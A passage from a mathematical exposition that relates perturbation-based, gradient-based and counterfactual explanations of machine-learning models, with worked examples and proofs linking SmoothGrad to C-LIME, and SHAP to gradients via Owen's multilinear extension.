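# How perturbation-based, gradient-based and counterfactual explanations of machine-learning models are related

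## The methods and the question left open in 2021

A machine-learning model turns input features into a prediction, for example the pixels of a photograph into the label "gazelle", or a person's income and debts into a decision on a loan. A large neural network does this through millions of interacting parameters, and reading them explains very little. A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's prediction, produced after training and without changing the model. It is local if it concerns the prediction for a single input. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) give the example of a model that predicts flu for a patient. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as counting towards "flu" and the absence of fatigue as counting against it, and a doctor can check that list against medical knowledge.

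The flu list is an attribution, meaning a list of numbers meant to measure each input feature's part in one prediction. Methods for computing attributions fall broadly into two families. A perturbation-based method uses the model's outputs on altered inputs, so it only needs to be able to query the model. A gradient-based method uses the derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs, so it needs a model that has derivatives, which rules out ensembles of decision trees. A counterfactual explanation gives an altered input that would have received a different prediction, instead of a number for each feature.

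Researchers long studied these approaches separately. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved that one gradient-based method and one perturbation-based method give the same explanation in expectation. They ended by asking how far such links extend. The answer depends on exact definitions, because methods with similar names often compute different quantities.

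In what follows, $f$ is the model, a function of $d$ numerical features with a single number as output (for a classifier, the score or probability of one class). The input to explain is $x$. Some methods also need a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for "feature absent". One small function serves as the running example:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2^2, \qquad x = (1,1), \qquad x' = (0,0).$$

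The output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Setting either feature to 0 makes the output 0, and $x_2$ is squared.

### Gradients and SmoothGrad

The simplest gradient-based attribution is the gradient itself, the list of partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$ at $x$. In the example, it is $(x_2^2,\ 2x_1x_2) = (1, 2)$, so a tiny increase in $x_2$ raises the output about twice as much as the same increase in $x_1$.

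For an image classifier the gradient gives one number per pixel, which people display as a heat map. These maps tend to look noisy, with bright pixels scattered where a person sees nothing relevant. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, conjectured that the derivatives fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. They followed one pixel's derivatives along a short line between two images that look identical to a person and that the network classifies correctly throughout, and the derivatives changed a great deal on the way. Their remedy is to average the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

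$$\mathrm{SG}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(a_k), \qquad a_k \sim \mathcal{N}(x, \sigma^2 I).$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(x, \sigma^2 I)$ is the normal distribution centred on $x$ with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every feature. On their image network, noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range gave the clearest maps, and using more than about 50 samples changed the maps little. They judged the maps by eye because nobody has a correct map to compare them with.

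As $n$ grows, the average approaches the expected gradient $\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(a)]$. In the example, $\mathbb{E}[a_2^2] = 1 + \sigma^2$ and $\mathbb{E}[2a_1a_2] = 2$, so SmoothGrad gives $(1+\sigma^2,\ 2)$. With very little noise, this is close to the plain gradient. At $\sigma = 1$ the two features tie, and with more noise $x_1$ ranks above $x_2$, so the width of the neighbourhood can determine which feature ranks first.

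### LIME and C-LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced. It starts by redescribing the input as a set of components that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. A vector $z$ of ones and zeros then records which components are present. LIME removes components at random, converts each $z$ back into an ordinary input $h(z)$ (greying out the missing patches, say), and queries the model. Finally it fits a simple model $g$, usually a linear one, to the answers:

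$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(h(z))\,\bigl(f(h(z)) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

The weight $\pi_x$ shrinks exponentially with the squared distance from $x$, so altered inputs close to the original count for more. The penalty $\Omega$ keeps the explanation short. In practice Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most $K$ components, which they choose with Lasso (a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero). They then fit the remaining coefficients by least squares and use them as the attribution.

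C-LIME, or Continuous LIME, is the simplified version that Agarwal and colleagues analysed. It leaves the features as they are, with no recoding into present and absent, and draws its perturbations from the same normal distribution as SmoothGrad. It then solves

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl(f(a_k) - b - w\cdot a_k\bigr)^2$$

and reports the coefficients $w$. There are no distance weights, because a normal distribution already puts most of its samples near $x$, and there is no penalty on complexity.

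Agarwal and colleagues proved that $w$ converges to the SmoothGrad attribution with enough samples, so the running example again yields $(1+\sigma^2,\ 2)$. Their theorem does not cover LIME as most people run it, because the standard software sorts numerical features into bins before fitting, a step that C-LIME omits.

### Shapley values, SHAP and KernelSHAP

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint cost or gain among players. To apply it to a model, one first needs a coalition game: a function $v(S)$ that gives the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. With $N$ for the set of all features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

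$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

The factorials come from averaging over every order in which the features can be added one at a time. The value for feature $i$ is the average change in the output when that feature is added.

The formula does not specify what it means for a feature to be absent. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and defined $v(S)$ as the expected output given the known values of the features in $S$. Because this expectation is hard to compute, they offered the simplifying assumptions that the features are statistically independent and that the model is linear. If both hold, one can fill in the average value of each missing feature.

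*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) showed how much this choice can change the attributions. One of its examples is a model that computes $y^2$ and never uses its other feature, $x$. The paper explains the model's output at a rare data point where both features equal 5, while everywhere else in the data $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2. The conditional version of SHAP attributes about 11.25 to $x$, half of the difference between this output and the average output, because knowing that $x$ is 5 reveals that $y$ is 5. Baseline SHAP, which takes an absent feature's value from a single baseline, assigns $x$ zero. SHAP is therefore a family of attributions, and a theorem about it has to specify the coalition game.

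For baseline SHAP the game is $v(S) = f(x_S; x'_{N \setminus S})$, with present features at their input values and absent ones at their baseline values. In the running example:

- $v(\varnothing) = f(0,0) = 0$
- $v(\{1\}) = f(1,0) = 0$
- $v(\{2\}) = f(0,1) = 0$
- $v(\{1,2\}) = f(1,1) = 1$

Whichever of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is added first contributes 0, and the other contributes 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature $\tfrac12(0 + 1) = \tfrac12$.

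The number of coalitions doubles with every added feature, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical. KernelSHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, recasts the calculation as a regression in the manner of LIME. It fits a linear function $\phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$ to the outputs for different coalitions $z$, with no complexity penalty and with the weight

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)},$$

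where $|z|$ is the number of features present. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, which forces the fit to be exact at both. In the example this means $\phi_0 = 0$ and $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 1$. The two single-feature coalitions each have weight $\tfrac12$ and output 0, so the regression minimises $\tfrac12\phi_1^2 + \tfrac12\phi_2^2$ subject to that sum, and the solution is again $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. When there are many features, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a sample of coalitions and approximates the Shapley values.

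### Integrated Gradients

A gradient describes the model at only one point, so it can miss a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-feature function, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, even though raising $x$ from a baseline of 0 to 2 accounts for the entire output.

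Integrated Gradients (IG) deals with this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input, and then multiplying by the distance that each feature travels:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

For the flat-topped function, the average slope between 0 and 2 is $\tfrac12$ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, as desired. In general, the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Completeness holds for the usual deep networks, which are differentiable almost everywhere. The user still has to pick a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for vision models and advise checking that the model's score at the baseline is close to zero.

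In the running example the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ consists of the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. There the partial derivatives are $\alpha^2$ and $2\alpha^2$, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha = \tfrac13, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha = \tfrac23.$$

The two add up to 1, the change in output between baseline and input. Baseline SHAP is also complete, so its two halves add up to 1 as well. But it evaluates the function only at the four corners of the square, where $x_2^2$ equals $x_2$, so squaring $x_2$ does not affect its attributions.

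### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, approached explanation from the side of the person whom a decision affects. Their standard case is a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that an income of £45,000 would have brought an offer. A counterfactual explanation in this sense is an input close to the one at hand that receives a different, specified prediction. To find such an input $c$ for a target output $y$, Wachter and colleagues solve

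$$\min_{c}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(c) - y\bigr)^2 + d(x, c),$$

where $d(x,c)$ measures the distance between $x$ and $c$. In practice they solve for $c$, raise $\lambda$, and repeat until the model's output is close enough to the target. Because the search can get stuck, they restart it from several random points, and the different solutions can serve as a varied set of explanations.

The choice of distance function strongly affects which counterfactual is found. In one test, a small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race. One student had a grade average of 3.1, an exam score of 39 and a predicted result slightly above the mean. Wachter and colleagues looked for the nearest student with a predicted result exactly at the mean, restricting race to its two recorded codes. Using plain squared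 Euclidean distance, they found a student with a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. Grade averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so even a large drop in grades added little to the distance.

They preferred a sum of absolute differences, each divided by the feature's typical spread in the data. With that distance, the grade average stayed at 3.1 and only the exam score changed, to 34. Such distances tend to give solutions that change few features, which makes the advice easier to state.

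Suppose the target output in the running example is 0.5. The nearest point on the curve $x_1x_2^2 = 0.5$ in Euclidean distance is about $(0.895,\ 0.748)$, which reduces $x_1$ by 0.105 and $x_2$ by 0.252. Under an unweighted sum of absolute differences, the nearest point is about $(1,\ 0.707)$, which leaves $x_1$ unchanged.

A counterfactual explanation may not be recourse, a change that a person can actually make to obtain the desired prediction. The search treats the features as independent of one another, and the formula allows it to propose a lower age. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual's relevance depends on which variables a person can change, and they deliberately use no causal model of how the variables influence each other.

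### One function, several answers

| Method | Output for $f = x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$ | What the two numbers are |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $(1,\ 2)$ | slopes at the input |
| SmoothGrad, and C-LIME in expectation | $(1+\sigma^2,\ 2)$ | average slopes around the input |
| Baseline SHAP | $(1/2,\ 1/2)$ | shares of the change in output from the baseline |
| Integrated Gradients | $(1/3,\ 2/3)$ | shares of the change in output from the baseline |
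| Nearest point with output 0.5 (Euclidean) | about $(0.895,\ 0.748)$ | a new input |

Some of the disagreement comes from units. A gradient is a rate of change, so it should be multiplied by $x_i - x'_i$ before it is compared with a share of the output. In this example that factor is 1 for both features, so the gradient stays at $(1, 2)$ and its entries sum to 3, although the output changes by only 1. Units cannot explain the gap between baseline SHAP and Integrated Gradients, because both start from the same baseline and divide the same total of 1. Baseline SHAP gives the two features equal credit, while Integrated Gradients gives $x_2$ twice as much as $x_1$, and both calculations are correct.

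### What the 2021 paper asked

In their "Future Work" section, Agarwal and colleagues proposed looking for links between other methods of the two families, "such as SHAP or Integrated gradients", and studying how both families relate to counterfactual explanations. They did not say what would count as a connection. It is also unclear whether they meant a link between SHAP and Integrated Gradients or a counterpart for each in the opposite family, as C-LIME is for SmoothGrad.

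Papers on this subject use the words "unify" and "connect" for at least three different claims.

Two methods are **equal for every model** if they return the same numbers for any function that meets technical requirements, such as having derivatives. KernelSHAP and the Shapley value are equal in this sense when both use the same coalition game and the regression covers every coalition. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim of this kind, and the table includes one for baseline SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

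**Equality under conditions.** Two methods agree if the model, data or settings meet some condition. If $f$ is linear with coefficients $w_i$, its slope is constant and each feature contributes the same amount regardless of the order in which features are added, so Integrated Gradients and baseline SHAP both equal $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. Sundararajan and Najmi show that, for a linear model with independent features, conditional SHAP equals baseline SHAP if the baseline is the average input. Such results are useful to the extent that real models come close to meeting the condition, and few people need a post hoc explanation of a linear model.

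Two methods can be related as instances of one template with different settings. Lundberg and Lee grouped six existing methods, including LIME, as additive feature attribution methods, whose explanations are all linear functions of variables that mark features as present or absent. They also pointed out that LIME's usual weights do not recover the Shapley values, so two methods in this class can explain the same prediction differently. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) derives KernelSHAP from a broader template, in which one chooses a simple type of model, a way of perturbing the input and a measure of error. A survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describes attribution methods through five such choices and separately lists proved reductions between particular methods. It excludes counterfactual explanations almost entirely.

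In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) also place different methods in one framework, but theirs includes counterfactuals. They describe both feature attributions and counterfactuals in terms of actual causality, a theory of what caused a particular event. In their reading, counterfactual methods look for feature values that were necessary for the prediction, while LIME and SHAP lean towards values that were sufficient for it. However, on three benchmark data sets, the feature rankings they derived from counterfactuals often disagreed with those from LIME and SHAP.

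## Proof that SmoothGrad and C-LIME give the same explanation

The 2021 result, Theorem 1 in the paper by Agarwal and colleagues, is an equation. If both methods draw their perturbations $a$ from the same normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(x, \Sigma)$, then

$$\mathrm{SG}(x) = \text{C-LIME}(x) = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a)).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise, normally $\sigma^2 I$, and $\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$ is a vector of the $d$ covariances between each perturbed feature and the model's output. The proof derives each method's limit separately, as the number of samples goes to infinity, and both limits are the same expression.

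### Least squares gives a covariance

With unlimited samples, C-LIME minimises $\mathbb{E}[(f(a) - b - w\cdot a)^2]$ over the intercept $b$ and the coefficients $w$. The perturbations average to $x$, so setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $b = \mathbb{E}[f(a)] - w\cdot x$. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]\,w + b\,x = \mathbb{E}[f(a)\,a].$$

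Substituting for $b$ and collecting terms yields

$$\bigl(\mathbb{E}[aa^\top] - xx^\top\bigr)\,w = \mathbb{E}[f(a)\,a] - \mathbb{E}[f(a)]\,x.$$

The bracketed term on the left is $\Sigma$ and the right-hand side is $\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$, so $w = \Sigma^{-1}\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$. When $\Sigma = \sigma^2 I$, each coefficient is $\mathrm{cov}(a_i, f(a))/\sigma^2$.

This half of the proof does not differentiate $f$. It gives the same formula for any noise, normally distributed or not, that has mean $x$ and an invertible covariance matrix, provided that $f(a)$ has finite variance.

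### Stein's lemma gives the same covariance

SmoothGrad's half rests on Stein's lemma, a result from statistics about normal distributions. In one dimension it is an integration by parts. The density $p$ of $\mathcal{N}(x, \sigma^2)$ has the derivative $p'(a) = -\frac{a-x}{\sigma^2}\,p(a)$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(a)] = \int f'(a)\,p(a)\,da = -\int f(a)\,p'(a)\,da = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}[(a-x)f(a)] = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))}{\sigma^2}.$$

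The boundary terms vanish because $p$ falls towards zero faster than any ordinary model's output grows. With several independent features, we repeat the calculation for each feature while holding the others fixed, then average over the others. The general version, which also allows correlated noise, is $\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a)) = \Sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(a)]$. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ completes the proof.

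We can check this result on $f(x) = x^3$ at $x = 1$ with $\sigma = 0.5$, where the plain gradient is 3. Both methods sample points $a = 1 + e$ with $e \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$. SmoothGrad averages the derivative $3a^2$ over these points and gives $3(1 + 0.25) = 3.75$. The C-LIME slope is the covariance of $a^3$ with $a$, divided by $\sigma^2$. Since $a^3 = 1 + 3e + 3e^2 + e^3$, the covariance is $3\sigma^2 + 3\sigma^4$, and the slope is $3 + 3\sigma^2 = 3.75$.

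With uniform noise of the same variance, SmoothGrad still gives 3.75, but C-LIME gives 3.45. The agreement depends on the noise being normally distributed, because the integration by parts uses the specific form of the normal density's derivative.

### A step function breaks the equality

Theorem 1 as printed places no condition on $f$. The version of Stein's lemma used to prove it requires only that the partial derivatives exist almost everywhere and have a finite average size, which is not enough for the lemma to hold.

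Take a model that outputs 1 when $a \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise, and explain it at $x = 0$ with $\sigma = 1$. Its derivative exists everywhere except at the jump, and is 0 wherever it exists. A random draw hits the jump with probability zero, so SmoothGrad gives 0. C-LIME gives

$$\mathbb{E}[a\,f(a)] = \int_0^\infty a\,\frac{e^{-a^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,da = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399.$$

The missing 0.399 is the boundary term left by integrating by parts on each side of the jump. It equals the height of the jump times the noise density at that point. *Avoiding Kernel Fixed Points* (2020) proves a version of Stein's lemma that keeps this term by using distributional derivatives, in which the derivative of a unit step is an infinitely narrow spike with area 1. SmoothGrad uses the ordinary derivative, so it misses this term however many samples it takes.

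In *A comment on Stein's unbiased risk estimate for reduced rank estimators*, Hansen (2017) uses the same step function to correct an earlier statistics paper that had treated differentiability almost everywhere as sufficient. The lemma requires the derivatives to have a finite average size and $f$ to be absolutely continuous along almost every line parallel to an axis, which means that integrating the derivative along the line recovers the change in $f$. A Lipschitz function, whose output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input, meets all the conditions.

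The lemma also holds for some discontinuous functions. Hansen proves it, with the same bound on the derivatives, for any $f$ that is continuously differentiable outside a closed set whose $(d-1)$-dimensional measure is zero. With two features, $f$ can therefore jump at an isolated point, because almost every horizontal or vertical line misses that point. Hansen's condition excludes a jump along a line segment, because the segment's length is not zero.

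### Which models satisfy the theorem

C-LIME has a simple meaning even for a model with jumps. Let $f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(a)]$ be the smoothed model, the average output over noisy copies of $x$. In the integral for this average, $x$ appears only in the noise density, so differentiating with respect to $x$ leaves $f$ alone:

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \int f(a)\,\nabla_x\,p(a)\,da = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}[(a-x)f(a)] = \text{C-LIME}(x).$$

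*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) shows that we can differentiate inside the integral whenever $f(a)$ has a finite second moment, as it does for every model with bounded output. C-LIME is therefore the gradient of the average output. SmoothGrad is the average of the gradient, so Theorem 1 holds when averaging and taking the gradient give the same result in either order.

In the running example $f = x_1x_2^2$, the smoothed model is $x_1(x_2^2 + \sigma^2)$, and its gradient at $(1,1)$ is again $(1+\sigma^2,\ 2)$. SmoothGrad and C-LIME both describe this smoothed function. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) similarly warns that Stein's formula gives an unbiased estimate of the smoothed function's gradient but a biased estimate of the gradient of $f$ itself.

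The theorem applies to ReLU networks because they combine linear maps with the function $\max(0, t)$, which makes them continuous and piecewise linear, and hence Lipschitz. It holds even at kinks, where the gradient is undefined. For example, for $\max(0, x)$ at $x = 0$, the slope is 0 for half of the samples and 1 for the other half, so SmoothGrad gives 0.5, as does C-LIME.

A decision tree does not satisfy the condition. It divides the input space into boxes and gives a constant output in each, so its gradient is zero everywhere except on the walls between boxes, which have dimension $d-1$. SmoothGrad would therefore assign zero to every feature of every tree, while C-LIME uses the changes in output across nearby walls and gives a usable answer. The two methods also disagree for a neural network if one explains its yes-or-no decision instead of the probability behind it.

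The same contrast arises in robotics simulators in which objects collide. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) uses the step function to show that averaged gradients can be biased when estimates from function values are not, and proves that the bias disappears if the function is Lipschitz continuous.

### From C-LIME back to LIME

Standard LIME differs from C-LIME in its binary features, distance weights and penalty. Of these, only the binary features prevent the theorem from applying to standard LIME.

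The distance weights are the easiest to deal with. Suppose C-LIME's regression weights each perturbation by $\exp(-\|a-x\|^2/(2\nu^2))$, a Gaussian kernel of width $\nu$. Weighting a sample by some factor has the same effect, in the limit, as drawing it more or less often by that factor. The weighted fit therefore equals an unweighted fit to samples whose density is proportional to

$$\exp\Bigl(-\frac{\|a-x\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Bigr)\exp\Bigl(-\frac{\|a-x\|^2}{2\nu^2}\Bigr) = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{\|a-x\|^2}{2}\Bigl(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}+\frac{1}{\nu^2}\Bigr)\Bigr).$$

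This is again a normal density centred on $x$, now with variance

$$\tau^2 = \frac{\sigma^2\nu^2}{\sigma^2+\nu^2}.$$

So C-LIME with a Gaussian kernel equals SmoothGrad with the smaller variance $\tau^2$. For $f(x) = x^3$ at $x = 1$ with $\sigma = \nu = 0.5$, $\tau^2$ is 0.125 and both methods give 3.375. Some authors omit the factor 2 from the kernel, in which case $\nu^2/2$ replaces $\nu^2$.

LIME uses ridge regression by default, which adds a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ to the error and pulls the coefficients towards zero. Agarwal and colleagues show that C-LIME with this penalty gives $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$. When every feature has equal noise, the penalty multiplies the whole explanation by $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$ and does not change the ranking of the features. In LIME's default settings, this shrinkage disappears as the number of samples grows. *From Model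 Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) points out that the total error grows with the number of samples while the penalty does not, and proves that LIME without binning, but with its weights and penalty, recovers the coefficients of a linear model in the large-sample limit.

The binary features are an obstacle because, for a given reference input, they confine LIME's samples to the corners of a box, where Stein's lemma does not apply. In the running example, with absent features set to 0, the corners are the four points that baseline SHAP uses. An unweighted fit without a penalty gives the coefficients $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Distance weights that favour the corner $(1,1)$ raise both coefficients equally, towards 1, so they cannot distinguish the two features, for the same reason that baseline SHAP cannot.

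The corners can also be far from the input. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) measured the distances for photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and found that LIME's samples typically lie about $0.7\|x\|$ from the original image $x$. A LIME coefficient is the effect of keeping a patch instead of replacing it, averaged over images in which many other patches are replaced, rather than a slope at $x$.

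### GLIME: changing the sampling distribution

GLIME generalises LIME by letting the user choose the sampling distribution, the error measure and the penalty. Tan and colleagues recover SmoothGrad by adding normal noise to $x$ and fitting a linear model by unweighted least squares with no penalty. They get the plain gradient by letting $\sigma$ go to zero. Their SmoothGrad result is the 2021 equality in a broader setting, and the proof again uses Stein's lemma. Their proposition also omits any continuity condition, so the step function is a counterexample to it.

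GLIME also explains why LIME's output changes from run to run. Weighting the samples and building the weights into the sampling distribution are equivalent in the large-sample limit, but they can give very different results with a finite number of samples. By the paper's formula, at LIME's default kernel width of 0.25 for images, an image with one patch missing has a weight of about $10^{-7}$. With half of 20 patches missing, the weight is about $10^{-70}$. LIME switches each patch on or off with equal probability, so with 20 patches only about 2 samples in 100,000 have at most one missing. In a run of 1,000 samples, nearly all the weights are therefore negligible, and the ridge penalty, which is harmless in the large-sample limit, dominates and shrinks the coefficients towards zero.

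Tan and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs with the image classifier ResNet18. They ran each method with ten random seeds and compared the 20 highest-ranked patches by the Jaccard index, which is the number of patches that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. LIME scored about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples. GLIME-Gauss is a variant that uses unweighted normal noise, much as C-LIME does. In a further test on ImageNet at the same width setting, it scored about 0.87 with 128 samples.

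The other main variant, GLIME-Binomial, keeps LIME's on-off patches but samples them with LIME's weights built in. It has the same limit as LIME and scored above 0.95 in that test. The score is somewhat suspect because, at a width of 0.25, the formula removes any given patch with a probability of about one in nine million. Almost every sample is therefore the untouched photograph, so ten runs on the same photograph will agree whether or not they reveal anything about the model.

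The paper also claims that GLIME-Binomial converges exponentially faster than LIME. It compares a sample size sufficient for LIME, which contains a factor of $2^{4d}$ in the appendix ($2^{8d}$ in the main text), with one sufficient for GLIME-Binomial, which contains no such factor. An upper bound on the number of samples LIME needs does not show that it needs that many, so the claim depends on the experiments.

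### How quickly the explanation can change

Two nearly identical inputs should usually get similar explanations, although stability of this kind can conflict with recourse. Agarwal and colleagues measure it by a Lipschitz constant $L$: moving the input by a distance $r$ changes the explanation by at most $Lr$. Their Theorem 2 states that if the gradient of $f$ never exceeds $G$ in length, both SmoothGrad and C-LIME have

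$$L = \frac{G}{2\sigma}.$$

More noise gives a more stable explanation, and the number of features plays no part.

The function $f(x) = |x|$ shows that the constant is too small. Its slope is $-1$ or $1$, so $G = 1$ and the theorem gives $L = 0.5/\sigma$. SmoothGrad averages the signs of the noisy inputs, which gives $2\Phi(x/\sigma) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At $x = 0$ this average has slope $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma \approx 0.80/\sigma$, which exceeds $L$.

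The error is a factor of 2 in Appendix A. For two inputs $x$ and $u$ with noise densities $p_x$ and $p_u$, the proof correctly bounds the change in the explanation by $G\int |p_x - p_u|$. It then calls this integral the total variation distance and applies Pinsker's inequality, which bounds that distance by $\|x-u\|/(2\sigma)$ for these two normal distributions. But the total variation distance in Pinsker's inequality is half the integral. With the factor restored, the proof gives

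$$L = \frac{G}{\sigma}.$$

Computing the integral exactly instead of using Pinsker's inequality gives a slightly better bound. The integral equals $2\bigl(2\Phi(\|x-u\|/(2\sigma)) - 1\bigr)$, which is at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\|x-u\|/\sigma$. So the best general constant is about $0.80\,G/\sigma$, and the function $|x|$ attains it. The theorem's qualitative conclusion doesn't change.

For C-LIME the theorem also needs $f$ to be Lipschitz. The step function's gradient is zero wherever it exists, which would make $L$ zero, but its C-LIME explanation depends on how far $x$ is from the jump. If the output of $f$ stays between $-1$ and $1$, differentiating the smoothed model twice shows that C-LIME has a Lipschitz constant of at most about $0.97/\sigma^2$ even when $f$ is not Lipschitz, so C-LIME is stable for decision trees too.

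### How many samples the limit takes

Anyone who runs these methods stops after a finite number of samples $n$. For SmoothGrad, Proposition 1 of Agarwal and colleagues states that

$$n \ge C\,\Bigl(\frac{G}{\epsilon}\Bigr)^2 \ln\frac{d}{\delta}$$

samples bring the explanation within a distance $\epsilon$ of its limit with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $C$ is an unspecified constant. Their proof bounds the error in each feature by $\epsilon/\sqrt d$, and that route should cost an extra factor of $d$. The stated rate is nevertheless right. The average length of the error is at most $G/\sqrt n$, and replacing one sample changes the error by at most $2G/n$, so standard concentration inequalities give the result without the extra factor.

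The dependence on $G$ can be a problem in practice. If we replace the step function with a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.001, the function is Lipschitz, so Theorem 1 holds, and SmoothGrad's limit near the ramp is about 0.399 when $\sigma = 1$. But only about one sample in 2,500 lands on the slope, where the gradient is 1,000. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in their images beyond about 50 samples. With 50 samples here, SmoothGrad returns exactly 0 about 98 per cent of the time, and otherwise usually returns 20. It needs about 40,000 samples to reduce its standard error to 0.1, whereas C-LIME's standard error is already about 0.04 with 50.

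SmoothGrad has lower variance on gentler functions. *Global Planning for Contact-Rich Manipulation via Local Smoothing of Quasi-dynamic Contact Models* (2022), a robotics paper, finds that for $\max(0, x)$ an estimate from function values is noisier than averaged gradients. How much noisier depends on the estimator. At the kink with $\sigma = 1$, directly averaging $a f(a)$ has a variance of 1.25 per sample, compared with 0.25 for SmoothGrad. C-LIME's regression reduces this to about 0.27 in large samples, because the fitted line accounts for most of the variation.

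For C-LIME, Theorem 3 assumes an output between $-1$ and $1$ and states the requirement

$$n \ge \frac{C\,d\,\ln(d/\delta)}{\min\bigl(\epsilon\sigma^2,\ \epsilon\sigma^3/\|x\|,\ \|x\|,\ 1/\sigma^2\bigr)^2}.$$

This bound is unreliable. One step of its proof requires $n$ to be at least of order $\ln(d/\delta)/\sigma^4$, so the last entry in the minimum should be $\sigma^2$, not $1/\sigma^2$. The proof also analyses a regression without an intercept, whose limit is $\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]^{-1}\mathbb{E}[af(a)]$. For a constant model $f = 1$ at $x = 1$ with $\sigma = 0.5$, this limit is $1/1.25 = 0.8$, whereas C-LIME, which has an intercept, correctly gives 0.

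The missing intercept also explains why the bound depends on $\|x\|$. Measuring a temperature in kelvin instead of degrees Celsius changes $\|x\|$ but no slope, so C-LIME's accuracy cannot depend on $\|x\|$. Agarwal and colleagues remark that one can leave out the intercept after centring the data. Centring repairs the formula, but it also sets $\|x\|$ to 0, where the printed bound is infinite. C-LIME still converges, by the law of large numbers, and in the paper's experiments about 100 perturbations were enough to bring it close to SmoothGrad.

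## Proofs that connect SHAP with gradients and local regression

The 2021 theorem has an exact counterpart for SHAP, in which the perturbations switch features on and off instead of adding noise to their values. A Shapley value depends on the model only through the coalition game $v$, so the natural perturbation is a mask, a vector $z$ with $z_i = 1$ if feature $i$ is present and $z_i = 0$ if it is absent. The value of the game when exactly the features in the mask are present is $v(z)$.

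The example for this section is $f = x_1x_2x_3$ at the input $(1,1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0,0)$. Its baseline game is $v(z) = z_1z_2z_3$, which is 1 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise.

### Owen's theorem

A function of masks has no ordinary derivative, because a feature is either present or absent. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, extended such functions to probabilities. If feature $i$ is present with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, the multilinear extension of $v$ is the expected value

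$$V(p) = \mathbb{E}[v(z)] = \sum_{S \subseteq N} v(S)\prod_{i \in S}p_i\prod_{i \notin S}(1-p_i).$$

It agrees with $v$ when every probability is 0 or 1, and it is linear in each $p_i$ separately. Its partial derivative is therefore the difference between its values at $p_i = 1$ and $p_i = 0$:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial p_i} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[v(z \text{ with } z_i = 1) - v(z \text{ with } z_i = 0)\bigr].$$

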